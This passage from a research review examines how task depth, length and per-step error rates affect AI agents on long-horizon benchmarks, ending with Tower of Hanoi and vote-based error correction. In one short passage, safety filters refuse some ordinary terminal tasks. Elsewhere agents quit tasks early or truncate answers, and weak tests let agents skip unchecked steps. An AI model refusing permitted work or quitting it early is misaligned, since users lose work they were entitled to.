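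- RST, which Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, describe, extends the solutions of existing tasks over fifteen rounds.

The other two are Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the human-reviewed part of *TerminalWorld* (2026), whose tasks come from recordings of people working in a terminal. The medians and percentages below cover only the tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved, and work is measured by the number of lines in the reference solution. TMax has no reference solutions, so its work figure comes from the commands DeepSeek sent.

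| Dataset | Solved | Depth of 3 or less | Median depth | Median turns without a limit | Median work (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 94 of 100 | 100% | 1 | 5 | 58 |
| FACET | 53 of 210 | 92% | 2 | 7 | 204 |
| SETA | 91 of 100 | 98% | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| RST | 58 of 200 | 79% | 2 | 7 | 119 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37 of 39 | 89% | 1 | 8 | 44 |
| TerminalWorld | 68 of 85 | 90% | 1 | 9 | 11 |

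Of the 296 solved synthetic tasks, 278 (94%) needed no more than three turns. In TMax and SETA, nearly nine in ten tasks needed only one turn, so an agent could send every command before seeing any output. Huang and colleagues cite published averages of 16.3 turns for TMax and 11.86 for FACET, but the median depths were one and two, respectively. Without a tight limit, DeepSeek took 6 to 10 turns on 170 tasks across all six datasets, and 96 of those tasks had a depth of one.

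The synthetic tasks contain more work than the human-curated ones, with a median of 68 lines against 17. But only 6% of them have a depth of five or more, compared with 10% of the human-curated ones. Automatic generation has therefore made tasks bigger but not deeper, at least among those DeepSeek could solve.

A tight turn limit hardly changes how many commands the model sends, since passing runs at the smallest workable limit contained 1.06 times as many command lines as passing runs without a limit. On tasks with a depth of one, however, the model wrote about twice as much text when it had only one turn, because it reasoned about what the computer probably contained instead of checking. A task with a depth of one can therefore still be demanding, but it tests reasoning rather than the ability to keep responding to new information.

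Poor tests may explain some of the result for TMax, because an agent can skip any step the tests don't check, which lowers the measured depth. When Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review their original tasks, it classified 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9% as giving away the answer. They have since repaired most of these tasks, and their paper now gives an average of 31.5 turns. Huang and colleagues cite 16.3, so they probably sampled the tasks before the repair.

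A larger gap is that 333 of the 734 tasks have no depth value because DeepSeek failed both attempts at them. FACET and RST account for 299 of these. In RST, the median solution grew from 67 lines in the first round to 374 in the fifteenth, while the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could solve in four attempts fell from 90% to 2.5%. The method is therefore least informative about the latest and hardest tasks, which may be deep or may just offer more chances to make a mistake. Huang and colleagues point out that runs on the existing datasets averaged only 6 to 13 turns even with the unsolved tasks included, but the length of a failed run doesn't show how many turns a successful one would have taken. The audit also left out tasks that need special hardware or large downloads, as well as *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 46 tasks built for long sessions.

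Only 11 of the 105 solved human-curated tasks had a depth of five or more. In these, agents spent their turns waiting for slow commands, reading long outputs and recovering from surprises such as an outdated command or a truncated file. The turns spent waiting and reading depend partly on the harness, which let an agent wait at most 60 seconds per turn and showed it at most 10,000 bytes of new output. A ten-minute compilation would take about ten turns with this limit, but only one if the harness waited for it to finish.

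### Does depth predict failure?

Huang and colleagues tested whether deeper tasks are harder by comparing depth with other models' published success rates on the two human-curated datasets. They used rank partial correlation, which measures whether tasks that rank higher in depth rank lower in success rate after controlling for work. The correlation was −0.31 over all 105 tasks and −0.49 on Terminal-Bench alone. A correlation of −0.31 means that depth accounts for about a tenth of the variation in success rank that work leaves unexplained.

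Once depth was known, the number of turns a model took without a limit did not help predict its success rate (correlation +0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to +0.26). The difficulty labels in three of the synthetic datasets also barely predicted success, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.11. Difficulty ratings from the people who wrote Terminal-Bench predicted it better, with a correlation of −0.46. Nine of the 11 sampled tasks they rated hard had a depth of at least two, compared with eight of the 28 they rated easy or medium.

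Depth and work seem to matter in combination. Huang and colleagues split the human-curated tasks into four groups, by whether depth was at least two turns and whether work was above the median. Tasks high on both averaged the 29th percentile of success. The other three groups averaged between the 53rd and 59th, so tasks high on only one were no harder than tasks low on both. An agent can script a long list of predictable operations, and a small task leaves little to get wrong after each look at the output. Because "deep" here means only two or more turns, the result shows that large tasks are harder when they require looking at the output at all, but it provides little evidence about chains of 20 or 40 turns.

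Luck could also produce a link between depth and failure. A model that passes a task only occasionally may fail both attempts even when the turn limit is long enough, which inflates the measured depth on the tasks that other models find hard. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on tasks that DeepSeek had passed in both of its unlimited attempts. The correlation strengthened to −0.43, so luck does not explain the link.

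Unfamiliar software is a more serious alternative explanation. It surprises the agent more often, which adds turns, and it makes each decision harder to get right. Depth would then correlate with failure even if the extra turns didn't cause it. Separating the two effects would require tasks that vary in depth while the difficulty of each step stays the same.

### Building tasks segment by segment

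Because the existing datasets had so few deep tasks, Huang and colleagues built their own. They started from 136 software environments, mostly from TerminalWorld, and favored uncommon programs with several interacting parts. In each environment, an agent plans an overall goal and divides it into three to six segments, usually six. For each segment, it writes the instruction, does the work, and then writes the solution and tests based on what the software actually did. The next segment starts from the resulting state.

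Every segment must include a "key step" where the usual approach goes wrong in a way that only running the commands reveals. The agents under test receive the segments one at a time in the same terminal session. Each instruction describes the results the tests will check but not what will go wrong.

In one task, the agent builds a plugin for a VPN (a private network connection) and must then make it work with a newer version of the program that loads it. The agent can copy the file into the new version's folder, but the program looks for plugins in a different folder, so the agent has to load the copy from its full path to confirm that it works. The agent then packs everything into an archive. The archive unpacks elsewhere without an error, but its contents don't work there until the agent changes the file paths stored inside. In the last two segments, the agent turns the archive into an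 installable package and moves the installation to a new location. With no turn limit, DeepSeek completed the task in 37 turns. Neither model completed it within 20, so the task's measured depth is 40.

Huang and colleagues accepted 105 tasks, at about $1.08 each. DeepSeek solved 54 of them, with a median depth of 40 and none below 10. For 35 of the solved tasks, they could also measure the original task from the same environment. Of those originals, 26 had a depth of one, while all 35 new tasks had a depth of at least 20, so the software alone does not explain the depth.

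To check that later segments need earlier ones, they replayed the reference solutions with a key step removed. That segment's tests then failed in 598 of 604 cases, and the next segment's tests failed in 421 of 500, so about five in six links between segments are real dependencies. This confirms a chain of up to six segments, but it does not show that each of the 40 or so turns depends on the one before.

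Handing out six segments one at a time forces an agent to take at least six turns. To see how much of the depth came from this, Huang and colleagues merged the segments of each of 25 tasks into one instruction. The measured depth fell for only eight tasks, by one limit on the scale for seven of them and by two for the other. In nine of the remaining 17, the model could no longer finish within the original limit, which weakens the evidence from that group because merging may have made those tasks harder in other ways.

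Waiting can't account for most of the depth either. The median successful run took 45 turns and 12.7 minutes. Even if the agent had spent all that time waiting, at one minute per turn, it would have used only about 13 turns. Shorter waits could use more turns, but would also leave less time for everything else.

### Six models on the deep tasks

Huang and colleagues then ran six models twice on each task, without a tight turn limit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47% of its runs, GPT-6.1 Sol 44%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 40%, MiMo-V2.6-Flash 30%, GPT-6 Luna 20% and GLM-5.3-Flash 17%. Claude's score leaves out 15 tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol's leaves out seven, mostly because the companies' safety filters refused them. Ninety tasks have results from all six models, and 29 of those went unsolved. Huang and colleagues did not test OpenAI's larger GPT-6 Astra.

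Many failures had little to do with losing track of a long chain. GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash submitted work within three turns, without checking it, in about a fifth of their runs. GLM also broke its own terminal session in 13% of its runs, and MiMo ran out of time or turns in 33%.

Depth still predicted success among these tasks. With work held fixed, its correlation with the average success rate of four of the models was −0.29, close to the figure for the human-curated tasks. But the estimate comes from only 52 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.53 to −0.02, so the true correlation could be strong or close to zero.

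Training on the deep tasks also helped, though it is unclear whether their depth was the reason. The small model Qwen3-8B rose from 2.6% to 4.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 after training on successful segments from these runs, but Huang and colleagues did not compare it with a model trained on an equal amount of shallow data. Ivison and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a different small model on more than a dozen datasets. Their own dataset, TMax, in which every solved task in the audit had a depth of three or less, raised the model's score on the same benchmark from 20.5% to 29.6%. RST, the deepest of the four synthetic datasets, raised it to 27.3%. The margins of error overlap, but training on shallow tasks can evidently improve an agent a good deal.

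### How a small gap per segment becomes a large one

Among runs that reached a given segment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed it 88% of the time on average, and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. Over six segments the difference multiplies:

0.88^6 ≈ 0.46 and 0.74^6 ≈ 0.16

Claude is about a fifth more likely than GLM to finish each segment, but nearly three times as likely to finish all six. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* makes the general point that small gains in accuracy per step lead to large gains in the length of task a model can complete. A model that succeeds on 88% of segments has an even chance of getting through five or six in a row. If it halved its failure rate, from 12% to 6%, it would have an even chance of getting through 11.

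The calculation necessarily matches the observed shares of 47% and 16%, because the averages are geometric means, which by definition give the overall share when raised to the sixth power. The match is therefore not evidence that the segments were equally hard or that failures were independent.

To find out whether a long run makes the later work harder, Peng, Lyu and colleagues propose in *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) to test the stages separately and use those results to predict success on the whole task. If an agent passes each of six stages 90% of the time, it should complete the whole task 53% of the time. If it actually succeeds 40% of the time, something about doing the stages in one run has lowered its success rate. They call the logarithm of the ratio between the two success rates the "horizon residual".

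Huang and colleagues' pass rates per segment can't provide the prediction, because the agents had already done the earlier segments in the same session. But the tasks would suit the experiment well. A researcher could run the reference solution for the first three segments and start a fresh agent on the fourth. If fresh agents passed the fourth segment more often than agents that had done the first three themselves, the long session would be hurting performance in addition to giving agents more chances to fail.

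## Built tasks that grow in depth or in breadth

Researchers who write their own tasks can choose how many steps each task has and which steps depend on which. In principle, this lets them test whether depth itself causes failure, a question the audit of terminal tasks could not settle.

Such a test has to keep the amount of work the same. If every step has to succeed, an agent with a constant error rate per step fails more often on a longer task, whether or not the steps are linked. A longer task also gives the model more text to read, which can lower its accuracy.

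A fair test would use the same 12 operations in different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Work | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 separate operations | 12 | 1 |
| Three chains of four | 12 | 4 |
| One chain of 12 | 12 | 12 |

If an agent gets each operation right 95% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete all 12 operations about 54% of the time in each arrangement. A lower score on the single chain would be evidence that dependence itself lowers accuracy. Most designs increase the amount of work and the length of the chain together. *R-Horizon* (2025), for example, joins separate reasoning problems into a sequence in which later problems depend on earlier ones, so each added problem adds both work and a link. The missing control would present the same problems in one prompt without the links.

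### Inserted steps and joined tasks

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens short tasks in two ways. The paper defines a task's intrinsic horizon, H*, as the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, has an intrinsic horizon of eight actions, from the first search to the checkout.

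The second measure, compositional depth, is the largest number of decision points on any path through the task. The instruction "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" has a compositional depth of three. A sequential workflow has a compositional depth of one, however many steps it has, so this measure is very different from serial depth. In the experiments, s, the symbol for compositional depth, instead stands for the number of subtasks in a task, which is a simpler measure.

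"Depth extension" inserts necessary steps between existing ones. A version of one of their operating-system tasks might look like this:

- Before: find the log files → make a.log writable.
- After: find the log files → make them all read-only → check that this worked → make a.log writable.

"Breadth extension" joins separate tasks into one. One of their shopping tasks combines three questions, none of which needs the answer to another:

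- Before: report the total of the latest canceled order.
- After: report the total of the latest canceled order; report the total of the latest pending order; say what customers think of a brush from Sephora.

Wang and colleagues give a formula for the intrinsic horizon of each kind of extended task:

depth extension: H*(s) = H*(base) + Δ(s)

breadth extension: H*(s) = H*₁ + H*₂ + … + H*ₛ + ε(s)

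Δ(s) is the number of inserted actions, typically one or two permission checks per level in operating-system tasks and two or three filters per level in database tasks. ε(s) is the number of extra actions needed to switch between tasks and check that one has not disturbed another. In both formulas, each new level adds required actions, so the design does not separate depth from length. The design also can't compare depth with breadth, because Wang and colleagues inserted steps in operating-system and database tasks but joined tasks in web and robot settings. One of their captions, however, groups the database tasks with the joined ones. Applying both extensions to the same starting task, up to the same H*, would have allowed that comparison.

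GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted more than 700 tasks in 3,132 runs, and 36% of the runs succeeded. In every domain, success dropped sharply over a narrow range of levels, called the breaking region. Success fell after very few additions on web tasks but held up for longer on operating-system and database tasks. The web and operating-system tasks were built from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, which would exaggerate the first drop.

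Success rates fell fastest on the robot tasks, in which the model controls two simulated arms that move colored cubes. Over four levels of extension, GPT-5-mini's success rate went from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7%, and Claude's went from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. Joining the tasks evidently made them harder. If the levels contained one, two, three and four tasks, and each task had stayed as easy as it was alone, GPT-5-mini's rate would have fallen only to about 86%, 79% and 74%.

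The model wrote its whole plan before the simulation started and received no feedback, so a long chain of observations and decisions can't be the reason. Measured in turns, every robot task had a depth of one. The joined tasks also shared the same arms and table, which made them less independent than the word "breadth" suggests. The model had to keep track of how each earlier action would have changed the scene without being able to see it. In one failed run, it sent the right arm to pick up a second cube while that arm was still holding the first.

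Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven types: undetected changes in the environment, misread instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, forgotten constraints, limited memory and accumulated errors. A language model did most of the sorting, and its labels agreed closely with a human expert's on a sample of 40 failed runs. Planning errors made up 95% of failures in robot tasks, 79% in database tasks, 75% in web tasks and 37% in operating-system tasks, where misread instructions accounted for another 26%.

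They conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. But they break failures down by domain and model, not by task length, so the published breakdowns don't show this shift. It is also unclear which models the breakdowns cover, because some captions attribute the same success rates to two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Business workflows of up to a million tokens

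In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) generate much larger tasks in seven simulated businesses: finance, field maintenance, social media campaigns, logistics, research, documentation and manufacturing. They measure a task's workload by having a rule-based program complete it and counting the tokens in the program's tool calls and their results. They group the tasks into five workload bands, with upper limits ranging from about 64,000 to about a million tokens.

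In the documentation business, the agent has to reconcile, review and publish pages that set limits for engineering teams. Each page draws on the published version of a page from the previous stage, and some also draw on pages from other chains. In its simplest form, adding a stage looks like this:

- Before: A1 → A2, B1 → B2, C1 → C2 (six pages, depth two).
- After: A1 → A2 → A3, B1 → B2 → B3, C1 → C2 → C3 (nine pages, depth three).

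The task generator has separate settings for the amount of work and the pattern of dependencies, so it could put nine pages in a single stage or in one long chain and adjust the details until the workloads matched. Liu and colleagues did not report such a comparison, so the benchmark's results do not yet show how much dependencies reduce performance at equal workload.

The closest substitute is to compare businesses whose tasks grow in different shapes. In documentation, the number of stages is always about a third of the number of pages, so larger tasks get deeper but no wider. In manufacturing, larger tasks mostly get wider:

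| Business and band | Size | Levels | Items per level | Success, Grok 4.6 | Success, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, 64K | 6–10 pages | 2–4 | about 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Documentation, 1M | 52–105 pages | 18–35 | about 3 | 100% | 67% |
| Manufacturing, 64K | 12–14 orders | 2 | 6–7 | 90% | 57% |
| Manufacturing, 1M | 140–272 orders | 4–5 | roughly 30–70 | 0% | 0% |

In the largest band, the documentation tasks had several times as many levels as the manufacturing tasks, yet Grok completed all of them and none of the manufacturing tasks. A strong agent can evidently manage a chain of 35 stages if each stage repeats the same procedure. For each page, the agent fetches the current parent pages, runs a supplied script, submits the result for review, publishes it and updates a tracker. In manufacturing, it has to coordinate machines, stock, maintenance and quality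 checks across many orders. The two businesses differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish whether depth is harmless, but it does show that depth is a poor guide to difficulty when the steps differ.

Across all five models and seven businesses, the average share of local goals (such as pages or orders) completed fell from 90.4% in the smallest band to 46.8% in the largest. Breadth alone could explain some of the results for whole tasks. In finance, the share of local goals GPT-5.6 Sol completed fell only from 94% to 86%, but its rate of complete success fell from 67% to zero. The largest finance tasks contain between 480 and 1,152 packages of work. An agent that got each package right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 480 right less than 1% of the time.

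Agents also stopped early. Among the failed final answers for which Liu and colleagues had full measurements, 54% in the largest band came from agents that had met less than a quarter of their goals and used less than half of their allowed tool calls, compared with 2.4% in the smallest band. On one documentation task, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after 11 of 81 pages, having used 172 of 1,715 permitted calls. When the system asked it to confirm that it was ending the task, it did. The harness had not yet condensed any of its history, so lost information doesn't explain why it stopped.

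Much of this behavior depends on the software around the model. On a set of 50 finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 18% of the time in the standard harness and 84% of the time in OpenAI's Codex. Codex used a different tool interface and managed the model's history differently, so it isn't clear which change helped. But because the tasks and their dependencies were the same, the low scores in the standard harness are weak evidence of how long a chain the model can handle.

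Two of the study's measurements relate more directly to dependencies. When the harness replaced old conversation with a summary, some later steps needed results that had been deleted. The agent's first attempt at such a step passed 77.2% of the time, compared with 84.5% when the needed results were still in the conversation. After further attempts, the gap narrowed to about two percentage points, because agents could look up the missing results again. This comparison concerns access to earlier results, so it reflects dependency distance and memory more than depth.

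The other measurement comes from the social media business, where agents submitted figures that a script had computed correctly from the inputs they gave it. The next operation rejected 3.4% of these submissions in the smallest band and 16.5% in the largest. Most rejections concerned required sources from earlier posts or the current load on an audience. Keeping results consistent with all earlier work became harder as the tasks grew, though here too the number of dependencies grew with the amount of work.

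### A running total

The tasks in both benchmarks require an agent to plan as well as execute. In the main experiment of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues removed the need to plan. They give a model a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. It needs no outside knowledge and does not have to plan, so any mistake is an execution error.

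The experimenters control the number of turns and the number of words per turn separately, and the total number of steps is the product of the two. If "river" is 12, "table" is −30 and "cloud" is 7, a small task and its two extensions look like this:

- Before: river → 12; table → −18; cloud → −11 (three turns, one word in each).
- More turns: the same, followed by three more turns of one word.
- More work per turn: still three turns, but with two words in each.

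They first gave models one word per turn and had them answer without reasoning in writing. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If a model is right with a constant probability p at each step, the number of steps it can complete with probability one half is:

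H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a model is right on 99% of steps, its success rate would drop to one half after about 69 steps. To drop that far within 15 steps, it would have to be wrong on about 4.5% of steps from the start. The models began with almost no errors and made more as they went on.

The growing conversation may have made the task harder, or the models' own mistakes may have led to further mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that all of them were correct or a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had updated the previous total by the right amount, even when that total was itself wrong.

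Both explanations were partly right. With a correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed close to perfect. But the models, including the largest ones, became less accurate as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and a history full of mistakes may make another mistake a likely continuation.

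Self-conditioning makes later turns in a long run depend on earlier ones in ways the task itself doesn't require. A wrong answer at turn 20 makes an error at turn 60 more likely, even if all turn 60 needs from turn 20 is a number to add to. Self-conditioning could also hurt an agent that summarizes a thousand unrelated documents in one conversation.

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which may be why the errors had no influence. For models without such reasoning, showing only the most recent turns also helped. That works for a running total, because the latest total contains everything that matters, but it would fail on a task that needs a detail from much earlier. Asking models to recheck their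 previous answers did not reliably help, because they sometimes made mistakes while checking and used up their context window sooner.

It is unclear how common self-conditioning is in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed runs and judged that about 20% of failures on the GAIA benchmark, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. HORIZON's category of accumulated earlier errors accounts for only 0.1% of failures in operating-system tasks and none elsewhere. The difference may come from labeling, since Wang and colleagues favor the cause closest to the point where a run goes wrong. If an agent repeats a bad plan five times, one reader could call that a planning error and another self-conditioning.

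Reasoning also greatly increased how much models could do within one turn. Without it, the models tested could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These sums take a lot of work but not necessarily a long chain of dependent steps, since adding 2,176 numbers in pairs takes only 12 rounds.

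However, it did matter whether the computation was serial. Sinha and colleagues compared step-by-step reasoning by the model Gemma3-12B with a majority vote over many direct answers it generated in parallel, using the same total amount of text for each. The vote helped only slightly, far less than step-by-step reasoning.

### Training on longer tasks

Length also affects how well a model learns. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, trained agents on tasks with the same decision rules but different numbers of required actions, including Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. In Sudoku, such a change could look like this:

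- Before: a grid with five empty cells, so at least five actions.
- After: a grid with 15 empty cells, so at least 15 actions under the same rules.

Longer tasks made training severely unstable even though the reasoning was no harder. The agents rarely found a complete solution by trial and error, and it was hard to tell which earlier actions had caused each success or failure.

The first problem grows quickly as tasks get longer. If an untrained agent picks the right action 80% of the time and earns a reward only for a complete solution, it is rewarded in about 33% of attempts at a five-action puzzle, 11% at ten actions and 4% at 15. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) reports that useful feedback also became scarcer in Sudoku puzzles as the minimum number of actions rose from 5 to 10 to 15. In a simplified mathematical model, *h1* (2025) proves that the number of attempts needed for a useful training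 update grows exponentially with task length. Training on short tasks first and gradually lengthening them avoids this growth.

Kim and colleagues stabilized training by reducing the number of decisions. They let agents use higher-level actions that bundle several steps, or divided the goal into subgoals. If one action could fill three Sudoku cells, for instance, the grid with 15 empty cells would take five actions. Both changes improved performance, and agents trained on shorter versions could often solve longer ones without more training.

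These results are about length and would probably hold for tasks with little depth. Once a player has worked out a Sudoku solution, they can fill the cells in any order, so 15 actions need not form a chain of 15. Bundling doesn't distinguish length from depth either, because it reduces both the number of actions and the longest possible chain of them.

The transfer from short tasks to long ones also has limits. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to complete every four-step test workflow, but it completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and no 16-step ones. Even when the experimenters gave it a correct record of all earlier steps, its accuracy beyond the fourth step was 69% in the eight-step workflows and 50% in the 16-step ones. At 69% accuracy per step, the model would get all four later steps of an eight-step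 workflow right about 22% of the time. That is close to the observed 25%, so most of the failure comes from lower accuracy on the individual later steps.

### The same operations in a different order

In all of these experiments, success falls as tasks grow, and in several the quality of each step falls too. The models that kept running totals became less accurate from turn to turn, and Qwen3-1.7B was worse at later steps even with a perfect history. In SkillHorizon, agents that had failed a goal fixed it within seven more tries 88% of the time in the smallest band and 73% in the largest. Assuming a constant error rate per step therefore underestimates how hard long tasks are.

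None of these studies shows that the links between steps are responsible. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* acknowledges that its longer workflows are deeper and also produce more and larger files for the model to handle.

A less prominent experiment by Sinha and colleagues comes closest to the fair test. They fixed the total number of additions and varied how many the model did per turn, so the same work took many short turns or a few long ones. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns. Gemma3-12B did best at the two extremes and badly in between, and no pattern held for both model families. But this experiment changes how often the model reports a total, while the total depends on the same numbers either way.

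A small change to the task would isolate the effect of making each answer depend on the previous one. The model would add each new number either to its own previous answer or to a figure printed in the prompt. Both versions would require the same lookups, additions and number of turns.

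## Tower of Hanoi in a million moves: a long chain of small local steps

A running total is an easy chain to follow because each step needs only the latest sum. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle Édouard Lucas presented in 1883, has almost the same property. Experimenters can make it as long as they want by adding disks.

The puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C, and a stack of disks on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to peg C, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can move only to an empty peg, so all the others must first go to peg B. A stack of n disks therefore takes as many moves as a stack of n − 1, then one move for the largest disk, then the same number again to put the others back on top:

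moves(n) = 2 × moves(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and 20 take 1,048,575.

### Failure at eight disks

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked for a full list of moves and checked each list with a simulator. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well with a few disks, began to fail at seven or eight, and solved almost none of the puzzles with a few more. They also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, although they had plenty of room to write more. Putting the algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, made no real difference.

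Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment had treated a failure to write out long lists of moves as a failure to reason. Each move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution to a puzzle with about 12 disks. Some models cut their lists short on purpose, and one model's output gave the reason as "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen also pointed out that another puzzle in the experiment, a river-crossing problem, had no solution at the larger sizes.

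Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the impossible river crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks. But output limits explain little of the failure at eight disks, where listing all 255 moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models misestimate how much they can output. That would explain why some lists end early, but not why they contain illegal moves, the first of which typically came around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten.

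Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that it didn't need to write a long answer. It still began to fail at around eight disks. The models evidently knew a method, since they could program it, but they could not reliably work through the moves themselves. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, and again found that accuracy dropped sharply beyond a certain puzzle size.

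The number of moves did not reliably predict which puzzle was harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move tower of five disks almost every time but failed a river crossing that takes 11 moves. Lawsen argues that Hanoi is easier because a simple rule gives each move, whereas other puzzles require searching among many options. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen fewer river crossings in training.

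### One model call per move

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a system called MAKER that solved the puzzle with 20 disks without one wrong move. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that is not a reasoning model, and made a separate call for each move. The prompt contained the rules, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a fixed strategy:

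- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise (A to B, B to C or C to A).
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The model answered with the next move and the resulting position. Software put both into the prompt for the next call, and nothing else carried over.

For every move, the software collected several answers to the same prompt and accepted the first one to lead every other answer by k votes. Meyerson and colleagues set k to three. The software also discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and asked again. Long answers were usually a sign of confusion. The error rate rose from around one in a thousand to around one in ten when answers ran past about 700 tokens.

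### How voting repairs a small error rate

If a model gets each move right with probability p, and one wrong move ruins the solution, its chance of getting s moves right is p^s. An accuracy of 99.99% per move is hopeless over the whole puzzle:

0.9999^1,048,575 ≈ 3 × 10^−46

Such a model would make about 105 mistakes on average, and would have an even chance of getting past move 6,931 without one. To have an even chance of finishing without a mistake, it could average no more than about one per 1.5 million moves.

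To see what voting does, take the worst case, in which all the wrong answers to a step agree with each other. Suppose the right answer wins by k + x votes to x. That exact sequence of votes has probability p^(k+x) × (1 − p)^x. Now reverse every vote, so that the wrong answer wins by the same margin. The reversed sequence has probability p^x × (1 − p)^(k+x). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever x is. Since every win for the right answer has a mirror image of this kind, the same ratio holds overall:

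P(right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With an accuracy of 99.99%, requiring a lead of two votes cuts the error rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million. The formula gives these chances of completing all 1,048,575 moves:

| Accuracy of one answer | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | almost 0 | 99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 99.9% | almost 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
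| 99% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 34% | 99% |

GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy was close to the middle row, which is why a lead of three was enough.

### What the votes cost

On a longer task, the error rate per step has to be lower in proportion to the length. Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by p/(1 − p), which is 999 for an accuracy of 99.9%. A task a thousand times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger. In general, k grows with the logarithm of s. If one answer costs c, the expected cost of the whole task is approximately:

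cost ≈ c × s × k / (2p − 1)

With p held constant, the cost grows as s ln s. Going from a million steps to a billion would require a lead of four instead of three, so the cost would rise about 1,300-fold, not much more than the 1,000-fold increase in length.

The cost behaves very differently if each call has to produce m moves. Two answers now count as the same vote only if they match in all m moves. The chance that an answer is entirely right shrinks to p^m, and wrong answers can go wrong in many different ways, so the system has to collect more and more answers to find any that agree. Meyerson and colleagues count only the right answer and its likeliest rival as useful votes, and these together make up a share p^(m−1) of all answers. The cost is then:

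cost ≈ c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))

At 99.9% accuracy per move, using calls of ten moves costs less than 1% more than using calls of one. Using calls of 1,000 moves costs 2.7 times as much, and using calls of 10,000 moves costs about 22,000 times as much. Small batches might save money in practice, because the formula leaves out the cost of resending the rules and the strategy with every call. For large batches, the formula is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that a model is as accurate late in a long answer as at the beginning.

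### When the wrong answer wins the vote

Voting works only if a model's mistakes on a given step vary from one attempt to the next. In a trial on 10,000 of the moves, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice, and it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, move 10,241 took 18 votes. The prompt listed the eleven disks on peg C from bottom to top, beginning with disk 14 and ending with disk 2. In some answers, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The right answer eventually got three votes ahead.

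*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones. The puzzle takes only 195 moves with 13 checkers of each color. o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time, typically because it left out one checker from a long row of identical ones when it wrote out the new position.

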